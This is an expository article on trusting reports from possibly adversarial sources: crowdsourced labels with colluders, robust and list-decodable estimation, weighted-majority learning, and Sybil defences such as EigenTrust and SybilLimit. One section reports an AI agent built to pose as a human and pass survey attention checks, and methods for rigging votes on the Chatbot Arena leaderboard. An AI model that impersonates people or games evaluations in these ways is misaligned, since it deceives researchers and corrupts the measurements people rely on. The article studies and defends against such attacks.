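Karger and colleagues therefore assume that the average accuracy is above one half. If adversaries always lie, this puts the same limit on their share as a majority vote does. Karger and colleagues mention the alternative of defining the truth as whatever most of the crowd would say. This makes the assumption true by definition, but the method then measures popularity instead of accuracy.

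A few known answers also solve the problem, since the receiver only has to choose between two solutions. If the agreement rates show that Ana's accuracy is either 0.9 or 0.1, her answers to five photographs with known labels will identify the right one with 99% probability. The method then works whatever share of the crowd is made up of independent liars. However, *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) points out that known answers make little sense for tasks such as translating a paragraph, which has many good answers. It studies what a manager can achieve by judging a few items instead.

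### Colluders and camouflage

Estimating reliability can do more harm than good if labellers do not err independently. Suppose seven honest labellers are each right 70% of the time, and four colluders all report the result of one shared coin toss. A majority vote is right 87% of the time among the honest labellers alone, and 66% of the time among all eleven. The EM loop, starting from the majority vote of all eleven, ends up right only 50% of the time.

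In the first pass, the colluders are usually on the winning side because they vote as a block, so the loop estimates their accuracy at 0.83 and that of the honest labellers at 0.63. The four colluders then have a total weight of 6.4, against 3.7 for all seven honest labellers, and win every vote. In later passes their estimated accuracy rises to 1, while that of the honest labellers falls to 0.5. A better search would not help, because the model fits the data better when it treats the colluders as perfect and everyone else as a spammer. Under the model's assumption that errors are independent, four spammers would almost never agree on every item.

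Colluders can also win when they are a tiny share of the crowd, because a vote depends on their share of the answers to each item. Suppose a thousand honest labellers, who never err, each label five of a thousand items, so that every item gets five honest answers. If six adversaries label all thousand items wrongly, they outvote the honest labellers six to five on every item. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that majority voting and EM then get every item wrong, although the adversaries are only 0.6% of the labellers.

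A lone adversary can exploit the assumption that accuracy is the same on every item. Suppose it answers 980 items correctly and lies about the 20 that matter. Its estimated accuracy is 0.98 and its weight is 3.89, enough to outvote four honest labellers with accuracy 0.7 on each of those 20 items. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (Kurve, Miller and Kesidis, 2013) models a similar "crafty" adversary that answers easy items correctly and lies about harder ones, but tests only a simpler adversary that lies whenever it knows the answer.

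Checking labels against known answers is a weak defence against this. If the receiver checks 50 of the 1,000 items at random, it has about a 64% chance of catching at least one lie, and a single wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. If the adversary can recognise the test items, the receiver catches no lies. Limiting the weights helps somewhat. If the receiver weights each labeller by skill, the camouflaged adversary has a weight of 0.96 and an honest labeller with accuracy 0.7 has a weight of 0.4, so three honest labellers are enough to outvote the adversary.

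### Guarantees against arbitrary adversaries

Researchers have tried to replace the independence assumption with a limit on how many labellers violate it. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) comes closest to allowing half of the labellers to do so. The table compares its result with three others.

| Result | Adversaries tolerated | Main assumptions | What it guarantees |
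|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | Any share that leaves average accuracy above one half | All errors are independent, so there is no collusion | Few wrong labels if each item gets enough answers |
| Jagabathula and colleagues | No fixed share | Honest labellers are always right, except for a limited share who make mistakes | A limit on the number of wrong labels, which rises with the number of adversaries |
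| Kleindessner and Awasthi | Up to n/2 − 2 of n labellers | Honest labellers each have a constant accuracy above one half, and pairs of labellers share many items | Good estimates of every labeller's average accuracy |
| Ma and Olshevsky | A share just below 1/(2 log log n) | Honest labellers each have a constant accuracy, the receiver compares random pairs, and n is large | Correct skills for the honest labellers |

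An honest labeller with constant accuracy is equally likely to err on every item, so their errors are uncorrelated with everyone else's, including those of colluders. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method looks for a group of at least n/2 + 2 of the n labellers that fits this pattern. Any two groups of that size share at least four members, and the agreement rates among three labellers are enough to determine their accuracies, so two different solutions cannot both fit. Kleindessner and Awasthi also construct a case in which exactly half the labellers are honest and either half could be the honest one.

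In a crowd of 20, this guarantee allows eight adversaries. It assumes that they choose their answers without seeing the honest ones. It can also require a lot of data, since halving the proven error bound takes about 256 times as many items. The guarantee covers average accuracy, which is not enough to catch camouflage. If an adversary lies about 20 items without colluding, their errors are uncorrelated with anyone else's, so the method correctly estimates their accuracy as 0.98 and gives them a large weight.

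Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm can work even when some pairs of labellers share no items. For each labeller i, every partner j provides an estimate of i's skill, which is the product sᵢsⱼ divided by the current estimate of sⱼ. The algorithm takes a trimmed mean of these estimates, dropping the F highest and the F lowest, and repeats. It works if no labeller has more than F adversarial partners and the network of pairs is (2F + 1)-robust, a condition LeBlanc and colleagues defined for agreement between neighbours. When the receiver picks the pairs at random and keeps their number small, the share of adversaries the algorithm tolerates falls very slowly as the crowd grows. Ma and Olshevsky calculate that it would still be about 16% for a crowd of ten billion.

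They also added adversaries to 17 public data sets, and their method had the lowest error on 16 of them. On some of the larger ones, it still worked when about half the workers were adversarial, well above the share the theorem covers. Without added adversaries, other methods sometimes did better.

Jagabathula and colleagues let the adversaries see all the honest answers first, which makes some damage unavoidable. If only two honest labellers have answered certain items, two adversaries can label the same items and reverse every answer. The receiver then sees two pairs of labellers who contradict each other, and any rule that ignores the labellers' identities will get at least half of those items wrong in the worst case.

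Their algorithm keeps the damage close to this minimum. For each disputed item, it gives one penalty to one labeller on each side, spreading each side's penalties as evenly as possible. It then accepts the answer whose penalised supporter has fewer penalties in total. In the earlier example, the thousand honest labellers receive one penalty each, while the six adversaries share a thousand, or about 167 each, so the honest answer wins every time. Jagabathula and colleagues proved that the six could not spoil more than 12 of the thousand items with any other strategy. The proof does not cover the case where honest labellers all make occasional mistakes. In tests on five real data sets, however, removing up to ten suspicious workers improved the accuracy of six standard methods by 9.8% on average.

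Other work relaxes the assumptions. Jagabathula and colleagues say that the method in *Efficient Crowdsourcing for Multi-class Labeling* (2013), also by Karger, Oh and Shah, tolerates a small constant share of colluders if the receiver controls who labels what. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* uses agreement rates to split labellers into two groups, then identifies the honest group using either one trusted labeller or the assumption that most labellers are honest.

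### AI survey respondents and rigged leaderboards

Online surveys often use attention checks to catch people who click at random. These are questions with a known right answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that fills in surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. It also got past logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which are meant to expose a machine by asking for something most people cannot do.

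An agent like this can pass every check and still answer the questions that matter however its operator wants. Estimating reliability from agreement doesn't help with questions of opinion, because sincere people disagree about them. If a poll of 1,000 people splits 510 to 490, adding just 21 false respondents who choose the less popular answer reverses the lead.

Westwood's experiment shows what an AI agent can do but doesn't measure how many are already taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood's paper and two later articles overstate the threat and confuse separate risks. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of these critics works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers an analysis that found little sign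 of infiltration so far. Two of its authors also work for Prolific, but an outside researcher called the analysis rigorous.

People may be a larger problem than bots for now. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Litman's finding that many apparent bots were people abroad with limited English who filled in surveys for money. Some bought and sold worker IDs on Facebook.

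Public votes on AI models have a similar weakness. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors to compare answers from two of them and vote for the better one. The models' names are hidden, which is meant to stop voters from favouring a particular model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could still identify which model had written an answer with more than 95% accuracy. An adversary can therefore vote honestly most of the time and cheat only when the target model appears. In an offline simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

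*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang et al., 2025) describes a more efficient attack. All the ratings are linked, so a vote between two other models can also raise or lower the target model's rank. Experiments using about 1.7 million past votes showed that a few hundred rigged votes, less than 0.1% of the total, could improve a model's rank. So few are enough because closely ranked models are only a few votes apart.

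The site's developers worked with Huang and colleagues on countermeasures. The site already limited how quickly a user could vote and looked for malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and tests to block automated voting. These measures hinder rigging mainly by making it harder for one person to vote many times.

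## What can be recovered when honest sources are a minority

Sources that know the truth can be a minority even without an adversary. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, cite a survey in which more than 60% of respondents confidently accepted that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.)

No rule can tolerate more than half of the sources lying if the receiver must give a single answer immediately and has only the reports to go on. Those conditions often don't hold. The receiver may be able to give several answers, check a few items, find out later who was right, or require answers that anyone can verify.

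### Several answers instead of one

Suppose 100 thermometers hang in a large cold store at 4 °C. Thirty are honest and read within half a degree of the truth. An adversary controls the other 70 and makes 35 of them report about 9 °C and 35 about 15 °C. The median is then about 9 °C. But a receiver that knows at least 30 thermometers are honest can still narrow the temperature down to three values:

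1. Find a range one degree wide that contains at least 30 reports, and put its midpoint on a list.
2. Set those reports aside and repeat step 1 until no such range is left.

The list can have at most three entries, because each uses up at least 30 of the 100 reports. At least one entry must be within a degree of the truth. The honest readings all fit in a one-degree range, so the receiver must set aside at least one of them before stopping. That reading is within half a degree of both the truth and an entry on the list.

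*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this approach under the name *list-decodable learning*, which it credits to earlier work by Balcan and others. If the honest share is α = 1 − ε, the list needs roughly 1/α entries. The receiver must have a lower bound on α. If it wrongly assumed that 40 thermometers were honest, it would find no range with enough reports and return an empty list. If it assumed that only ten were honest, the list could have up to ten entries.

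The idea also works for reports with many coordinates. Lies close to the honest reports can't bias an answer much, and lies far from them form separate clusters. If honest reports have variance at most σ² in every direction, Charikar and colleagues' method gives at least one answer within about σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the truth, ignoring constant factors. For α = 0.3 this is 2.5σ, however many coordinates there are. With d coordinates, the method needs at least d/α reports, or about 33,000 when d = 10,000 and α = 0.3.

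In *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) give a short proof that the list can stay short when honest reports follow a normal distribution. Call a candidate mean plausible if its bell curve, multiplied by α, fits under the distribution of all the reports. Take a set of plausible candidates that are far apart, and assign each point in space to the nearest one. At least half of each candidate's bell curve lies in its own region, so each region contains at least a fraction α/2 of the reports. The regions don't overlap, so there are at most 2/α candidates in the set.

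A more accurate list has to be much longer. To include an answer within rσ of the truth, Chen and colleagues show that the list needs about

exp(C log²(1/α)/r²)

entries, where C is a constant, and that no method can avoid this growth. Halving r multiplies the exponent by four, so a list of 10 becomes a list of 10,000.

A list is good enough if every entry leads to the same action. Suppose the compressor should start when the temperature reaches 8 °C. If the listed temperatures are 9, 12 and 15 °C, the receiver can start it without knowing which is right, but if they are 4, 9 and 15 °C, the receiver can't tell whether to start it. For a single yes-or-no question, a list containing both answers is useless because it always includes the right one. For a thousand such questions, a list can be very informative because it may reduce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of answers to three.

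### A few trusted checks

If the reports leave 4, 9 and 15 °C as candidates for a cold store's temperature, one trusted thermometer would settle which is right. Charikar and colleagues call the general version of this problem *semi-verified learning*. The receiver has many untrusted reports, of which a share α are honest, and a few verified reports from the same distribution as the honest ones. About log m verified reports are enough to choose among m candidates.

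Choosing between candidate estimates can require checking far fewer reports than averaging trusted reports to estimate the truth directly. With 10,000 coordinates, the average of k trusted reports is off by about 100σ/√k, so getting within 2.5σ of the truth takes 1,600 of them. When the receiver chooses between two candidates, only the error along the line between them matters, and for a trusted report that error is about σ. If the candidates are 10σ apart, one trusted report will almost always identify the better one.

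Checks by a trusted expert are most useful where sources disagree. Suppose 100 people label every photograph in a collection as "wolf" or "dog". Twenty are always right, and the other 80 may lie and collude. If more than 80 people give the same label, at least one of them is honest, so the label is right. Otherwise, each label has at least 20 votes. The receiver then asks the expert about that photograph and dismisses everyone who got it wrong, which removes at least 20 liars and nobody honest. It lowers the threshold of 80 by the number of people dismissed. After four checks, no liars can be left, however many photographs there are.

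This method also defeats liars who answer most items correctly, because any lie with enough support to matter triggers a check. Its weakness is that it assumes honest people never err, so one mistake on a checked photograph gets them dismissed. Zeng and Shen use the same idea to train a classifier and allow honest errors, but only at a rate below α/16 on each item, which is 1.25% when a fifth of the crowd is honest.

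In a large collection, two people may never label the same item, so the receiver can't compare them directly. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar deal with this case in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*. A manager wants to pick out the best items from a collection, such as the best half of a set of translations. The result depends on three quantities:

- α is the share of raters who are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent.
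- β is the share of items that the manager wants to select.
- τ is how much worse the selected items may be, on average, than the true best ones, with quality measured from 0 to 1. The paper's own symbol is ε, which clashes with the adversarial share.

The other raters may collude and may know how the reliable ones behave. With as many items as raters, the method succeeds with 99% probability if each rater judges on the order of 1/(βα³τ⁴) random items and the manager judges on the order of log(1/(αβτ))/(βτ²). Neither number grows with the size of the crowd. The method has four main steps:

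1. Collect the ratings in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Most cells are empty.
2. Estimate each rater's favourite items, including ones that the rater never saw. To make this possible, the algorithm limits how many distinct patterns of taste the completed table can contain. Reliable raters share one pattern, so their sparse ratings reinforce each other.
3. Have the manager rate some random items, and score each row by how well its favourites do in the manager's ratings.
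4. Average the αn rows with the highest scores, and turn the result into a single selection.

The second step also gives every rater the same number of favourites. Otherwise, if only a tenth of the items were good, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half would have more influence than an honest rater. The manager's own ratings are essential when α is below one half, because an adversary could otherwise copy the reliable raters' ratings with the items shuffled, making the two groups indistinguishable.

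The workload is realistic for the manager but not for the raters. For α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, the formulas give about 175 items for the manager and 46,000 for each rater, before constant factors. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar say the figure for raters is probably not optimal, and the formula they hope might replace it would give about 100 items per rater.

The honest share can in principle be far smaller. In Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, each person answers r random yes-or-no questions, and each honest answer is wrong with probability p. A constant number of checks is then enough to recover nearly all the answers if

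α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

With ten error-free answers per person, the honest share only has to exceed 1/1,024. Any ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. If honest people make up exactly 1/1,024 of the crowd, the liars can make every set equally common, and the data contain no information. If the honest share is larger, the correct set is more common than average, so some other set must be rarer than average, and the receiver can rule it out. Doing this for every group of ten questions leaves only a few essentially different answer sheets for the checks to separate.

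This result is more a proof of possibility than a practical method. Meister and Valiant's approach needs on the order of nʳ people, where n is the number of questions and r is the number each person answers. With 1,000 questions and ten answers per person, that is 10³⁰ people. With two answers per person, a million people might be enough, but more than a quarter of them must be honest.

### Feedback over time

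A receiver that eventually learns the right answers can use them to decide which sources to trust next. This setting is known as *prediction with expert advice*, and *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) gives the standard solution. Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the receiver follows the answer with the larger total weight. Once the truth is known, the receiver halves the weight of every source that was wrong.

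Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, derives a limit on the receiver's mistakes. Suppose there are n sources, the best of them makes m mistakes and the receiver makes M. The total weight starts at n. Whenever the receiver is wrong, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, and halving it removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes the total is therefore at most n(3/4)ᴹ. The best source alone still has weight (1/2)ᵐ, so

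(1/2)ᵐ ≤ n(3/4)ᴹ.

Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

If the best of 100 sources makes ten mistakes, the receiver makes at most 40. This holds over any number of questions, even if the other 99 sources know the truth and collude. If ten of the 100 make no more than ten mistakes each, the limit falls only to 32, by the same argument.

The factor of 2.41 is a problem when even the best source is often wrong. If it errs on 300 of 1,000 questions, the limit is 739 mistakes, more than the 500 expected from tossing a coin. The receiver can do better by following one source at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Charikar shows that the expected number of mistakes is then at most 1.39m + 2 ln n, or 23 in the first example. Reducing a source's weight by less after each mistake brings the factor on m as close to 1 as the receiver likes, but increases the second term.

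The best source may also change over time, for example because an adversary takes over one source and releases another. Littlestone and Warmuth handle this by keeping every source's weight at or above a minimum, so a source that was often wrong in the past can regain influence quickly. The number of mistakes then grows with the number of changes.

An adversary can gain something by mixing truth with lies. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) considers one honest source, which is right with probability μ, and one liar who knows the truth. The receiver combines their answers by weighted voting, and its loss in each round is the share of weight on the wrong answer. If the liar must plan all its answers in advance, it can do hardly any better than lying every time. Lying every time does little damage,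 because the liar soon loses almost all its weight and the long-run loss is 1 − μ, the same as from following the honest source alone. Etesami and colleagues nevertheless consider it a weakness of weighted voting that a naive liar does nearly as much damage as a clever one.

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, show that a liar that adapts can do more damage. It lies when its share of the weight is one half, and if the honest source is right, that share falls to a third. It then tells the truth until the honest source makes a mistake, which brings its share back to one half. For μ = 0.9, this raises the long-run loss from 0.10 to 0.115. Charikar's bound implies that no strategy can raise the loss above 0.139. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that an adaptive version of the rule removes the liar's advantage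 from adapting in the long run.

### One decisive lie

These bounds count every mistake equally, however much harm it does. Suppose one source gives 1,000 correct answers while each of the other 99 makes at least ten mistakes. The others then have a combined weight of at most 99/1,024, or about 0.1, so the first source decides every answer alone. If it starts to lie, its weight falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 before the others can outvote it, so four wrong answers in a row are accepted. This is consistent with the bound, since four is well below 40. But if the first lie sends the company's savings to a thief, lowering the source's weight afterwards doesn't recover the money.

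Paul Christiano makes a similar point about training AI systems in *Low stakes alignment*. Suppose a system makes T decisions, each can cost at most D, and k decisions pass before the system can learn from a mistake. A typical guarantee limits the total loss to the order of Dk√T. If D is £100, k is 10 and T is 10,000, this comes to £100,000, or £10 per decision. If one decision can cost £1 million, the limit rises to £1 billion. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the damage possible before a correction is small compared with everything at stake. A receiver can lower D by limiting how much depends on any one answer, for example by capping the size of a payment.

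A low average failure rate isn't enough when some harm is irreparable. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe per decision adds up to a 63% chance over 1,000 decisions. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a trusted mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

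The result improves if the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in similar situations, and if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. As the agent makes more decisions, the share on which it asks for help and its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor both fall towards zero. For a receiver worried about betrayal, this suggests asking for a trusted check whenever a decision is unlike those already checked, however good the source's record. For example, a thousand correct answers about small payments are weak evidence that the source will answer correctly about a large one.

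The aggregator also has to receive feedback. A bank that lends only to applicants whom its advisers approve never learns whether the rejected applicants would have repaid. An adviser who lies only to get good applicants rejected therefore never loses weight in the bank's decisions. The bank could find out by lending to a few rejected applicants at random, which amounts to paying for trusted checks. Late feedback is less serious but still harmful. If the truth arrives 50 questions late, the trusted source in the earlier example can get 50 wrong answers accepted before its first penalty.

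### Answers that prove themselves

If the receiver can check an answer directly, one honest source is enough, provided that it knows the answer. Suppose the receiver asks 100 sources for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If 99 of them lie and one replies "83 and 97", the receiver can confirm that reply with a single multiplication. It can accept any reply that passes this check, even one from an adversarial source.

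Mathematical proofs can work in the same way. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules of logic. Finding a proof may take years, but checking one in this form is routine. The receiver then has to trust only the checker and the computer that runs it, but also needs enough time to check the proofs that arrive. If each check takes a second, a liar who submits a million false proofs can keep the checker busy for almost twelve days.

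Checking what sources submit can't reveal what they leave out. Suppose testers report faults in a program, and each report includes an input that makes the program crash. The receiver can run every input and list the faults that are confirmed. Liars can't add false faults to the list or remove real ones that an honest tester found. But if the honest tester missed a fault and the liars kept quiet about it, the list will be incomplete, and the receiver can't tell this from the list. To rule out other faults, someone would have to prove that the program is otherwise correct.

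Such a proof guarantees only the statement it proves, which may leave out something important. For example, a customer might want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the formal requirement might be that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a checker will rightly accept the proof. The requirement should also have included the condition that the output contains the same numbers as the input. An adversarial source that translates the customer's wishes into the formal requirement can leave a gap like this on purpose. Someone trustworthy still has to read the requirement, although it may be much shorter than the program or the proof.

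Many questions have no such test. A receiver can check that the quotations in a legal brief are genuine and that a translation leaves out no paragraphs, but not whether the brief's argument is fair or the translation reads well. For those questions, it still has to rely on votes or a trusted person's judgement.

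## Sybil attacks on votes and reputation scores

Any limit on the share of liars a method can tolerate, such as one half for a median, assumes that the receiver can count the sources. Online, the receiver usually counts accounts instead. Suppose eleven customers each give a plumber two stars out of five, and the plumber opens twelve accounts and gives five stars from each. The plumber is one of twelve people (8%) but holds 12 of the 23 accounts (52%), so the median rating is five stars.

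Fake accounts do less damage to guarantees that don't depend on the share of sources that are adversarial. If a receiver can check an answer directly, fake accounts can't make it accept a wrong one. For weighted voting with feedback, the limit of 40 mistakes with 100 sources rises only to 88 with 100 million, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of sources. Ordinary votes, ratings and agreement protocols have no such protection, so they need some way to limit how many identities each participant has.

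### How many identities one adversary can present

Douceur asks how a computer can tell whether two identities it meets on a network belong to different entities. An entity is a real participant, such as a person or a machine. An identity is a name that lasts from one message to the next, such as a cryptographic key. Douceur assumes conditions that favor the defenders. Every message reaches everyone within a known time, nobody can block the network, and nobody can break the encryption. If defenders can't tell whether identities belong to different entities under these conditions, they can't do so on a worse network.

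Without a trusted authority, a computer can test an identity itself, by demanding work that one entity could not do for two identities at once. It can also accept identities that others vouch for. Douceur proves two lemmas about each method:

- **Tests and unequal resources.** An adversary with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities, rounded down. The test has to be easy enough for the oldest laptop, so a machine ten times as fast can pass it ten times over.
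- **Tests at different times.** If the computer doesn't test all identities simultaneously, one adversary can present any number of them. It passes the test under one name, then uses the same resources to pass under the next.
- **Vouching by accomplices.** If q accepted identities are enough to admit a new one, q adversaries can admit as many fakes as they like. A smaller group can do the same if it has enough resources to pass q tests.
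- **Vouching at different times.** If the honest participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest adversary can present |C|/q identities, rounded down, where |C| is the number of honest participants. With 100 honest participants and five vouchers per newcomer, it shows a different name to each group of five and ends up with 20.

Douceur then shows that if a rule tolerates a share φ of adversarial identities and each adversary can present g identities, the rule tolerates only a share φ/g of adversarial entities. For example, the limit for agreement without signatures is φ = 1/3 of identities, so with g = 10 the limit is 1/30 of entities.

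This conversion is slightly too strict, because fake identities also increase the total. The exact limit is

φ/(g − (g − 1)φ),

which is 1/21 in the example. One adversary among 21 entities presents ten of the 30 identities, exactly a third. Both formulas fall towards zero as g grows, so no fixed share is safe against an adversary whose identities cost nothing.

### What each remedy makes scarce

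Every defence ties identities to something an adversary can't multiply freely.

| Remedy | What it makes scarce | How an adversary gets more identities | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | An issuer's approval | Deceives, bribes or hacks the issuer | Everyone has to trust the issuer |
| Computation | Processing power during a test | Buys or rents faster machines | Honest participants must all do the work at once |
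| Stake | Money that the holder locks up and may lose | Locks up more money | Influence follows wealth |
| Proof of personhood | Living people | Pays or tricks others into lending their identities | Someone has to check bodies or documents |

A typical computational test sends each identity a random number. The identity must find other values that can be combined with that number and put through a hash function to give an output ending in a long row of zeros. Finding them takes many attempts, but checking them takes one. All identities must take the test at the same time, because otherwise an adversary could use the same processor to pass it for one identity after another. For storage, Douceur suggests giving each identity a large block of random data and asking for excerpts at intervals, so that the adversary can't reuse the space for another identity, but this also fills most of each honest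 participant's disk.

Locked-up money has the same advantage as storage, since its owner can't use it for a second identity until the system releases it. If votes are proportional to stake, splitting £100 among 100 accounts gains nothing. But if a designer tries to limit the influence of the rich by giving each account votes equal to the square root of its stake in pounds, £100 gets 10 votes in one account and 100 votes when split equally among 100 accounts. Limiting the rich this way therefore requires knowing who owns each account.

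Some systems rely implicitly on an issuer of identities. Douceur's example is a file store that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on whoever assigned those addresses. A change to the internet's addressing rules that gave users many addresses would have weakened the store's defences even if its software had stayed the same.

A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, relies on human attention being scarce. But *SoK: The Evolution of Sybil Defense via Social Networks* (Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, 2013) puts the price of getting past one at a fraction of a cent.

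### EigenTrust and its trusted members

A system can try to make fake identities useless by giving them low reputations, instead of limiting the number of identities. In a trust graph, each member is a node, and the link from i to j is weighted by how much i trusts j. A *reputation function* computes each member's score from this graph. An average star rating is a simple example, but it gives a fake member's opinion as much weight as anyone else's.

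EigenTrust weights each opinion by the reputation of whoever holds it. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for networks where people download files from strangers and often receive fakes. Each member i subtracts its bad downloads from j from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides by its total over all members, so that the trust it gives out, cᵢⱼ, adds up to 1. The reputation of j is

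tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + apⱼ,

where a is a constant between 0 and 1, and p divides one unit of trust among a few *pre-trusted* members, such as the network's founders. Reputation appears on both sides, so the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

The scores also describe a random walk. A walker at member i usually moves to a member that i trusts, but with probability a it jumps to a pre-trusted member. A member's reputation is the share of time the walker spends at that member.

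The jumps are what protect the network from a closed group of fakes. Suppose 1% of the trust leaving honest members goes to fakes that trust only one another. Without jumps, the walker eventually enters the group and never leaves, so the fakes end up with all the reputation. With a = 0.1, their combined share is

(0.9 × 0.01)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 8%,

whether the group contains ten fakes or ten million. This protection disappears if a pre-trusted member belongs to the group, so Kamvar and colleagues recommend having very few.

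In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues of roughly a hundred members, 40% of whom were malicious and colluding, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Honest mistakes alone would have made about 5% of downloads fake. Malicious members did better by sending good files half the time, which raised the share of fakes to 28%. They needed even less effort when some of them sent only good files and passed the reputation they earned to accomplices who sent only fakes. Kamvar and colleagues say that EigenTrust doesn't address a member who sends one virus in every hundred files, and weighted voting has the same weakness to a single decisive lie.

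### Why a symmetric score cannot be Sybil-proof

A reputation function is *symmetric* if its scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on members' names. It is *Sybil-proof* if no member can gain by creating fake identities. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that a symmetric function can be Sybil-proof only if it is trivial, for example if it gives everyone the same score.

The argument is that an attacker can copy the whole network. Suppose Bea has the highest reputation in a network and Max has a low one. Max creates a fake for every member, including Bea, and gives the fakes the same links to one another as the real members have. The graph now has two identical halves, and swapping them leaves it unchanged, so a symmetric function must give the fake Bea the same score as the real one. Max now controls an identity that no real member outranks. More data about the links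 can't help, because Max can copy that too.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, note that the result covers scores like PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages. The result doesn't apply to EigenTrust, because the copy of a pre-trusted member is not pre-trusted, but EigenTrust still isn't Sybil-proof. A member can create one fake and have the two trust only each other. With a = 0.1, a walker who reaches the member visits it about five times before jumping away, instead of about once, so one fake raises the member's reputation roughly fivefold.

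### Reputation as flow

Flow offers a stricter limit. Treat each link as a pipe whose capacity is the amount of trust, and define a member's reputation as the most that can flow to it from the receiver. For example, suppose a receiver wants to judge a plumber and a group of fakes using these links:

| Link | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Receiver to Olga | 10 |
| Receiver to Piet | 6 |
| Olga to the plumber | 5 |
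| Piet to the plumber | 6 |
| Olga to one fake | 4 |
| Piet to another fake | 3 |
| Between any two fakes | 1,000 |

The plumber's reputation is 5 + 6 = 11. No fake can have more than 4 + 3 = 7, because all trust that reaches the fakes passes through the two links from Olga and Piet. Adding more fakes or increasing the capacities between them doesn't raise this limit. To raise it, the adversary has to win more trust from honest members. If it persuades another honest member to link to a fake with capacity 5, the limit rises to at most 12.

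Limiting each identity's reputation doesn't limit the group's total. A thousand fakes can each have a reputation of 7, so a receiver who lends each one £1 per point could lose £7,000. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's to rule out the most profitable Sybil attacks. One solution is to make each loan use up capacity on the links leading to the borrower. If a £3 loan to one fake uses three units, only four remain for all the others, and the total loss can't exceed £7. SumUp, a voting system, uses flow in a similar way to limit the influence of fake voters, and Ostra uses it to limit unwanted messages.

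This protection gives honest members low scores if they have few links to the receiver's circle, however reliable they are. Computing maximum flows is also slow on a large graph, a problem that Traupman considers too. Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, analyse a related trade-off for rankings in general, between resisting spam and preserving the order that the ranking would otherwise have given.

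### Looking for fakes in a social network

SybilGuard (2006) and SybilLimit (2008), both by Haifeng Yu and colleagues, use friendships to decide which accounts to accept. They assume that an adversary can create any number of fakes but can persuade only a few real people to befriend them. A friendship between a real person and a fake is called an *attack link*. If there are few attack links, following friendships at random rarely leads from real people to fakes or back.

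In SybilLimit, the checker and the account under examination each take many random walks through the friendship network and list the last friendship each walk crosses. The checker accepts the account if the two lists share an entry. If each list contains √m random friendships, where m is the number of friendships in the network, the lists share one entry on average, and tripling their length makes a miss very unlikely. For a Facebook sample with 816,886 friendships, √m is about 900. A fake account's walks mostly end among other fakes, where the checker's walks rarely go. SybilLimit also caps how many accounts each entry on the checker's list can admit, so that if one of the checker's walks does end among the fakes, it doesn't let them all in.

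With n honest users, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √n log n fake identities per attack link, and SybilLimit accepts on the order of log n. For a million users, SybilLimit's theoretical bound is a thousand times lower, and Yu and colleagues measured about a 200-fold improvement in simulations. SybilLimit's guarantee holds for on the order of n/log n attack links. It also requires the honest region to be well mixed, meaning that a short random walk from any honest user can end almost anywhere in it.

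Real networks often aren't like that. Bimal Viswanath and colleagues argued in 2010 that these methods in effect rank accounts by how closely they connect to the checker's community. An honest user's account in another town may look much like a fake one, and an adversary does best by befriending people near the checker.

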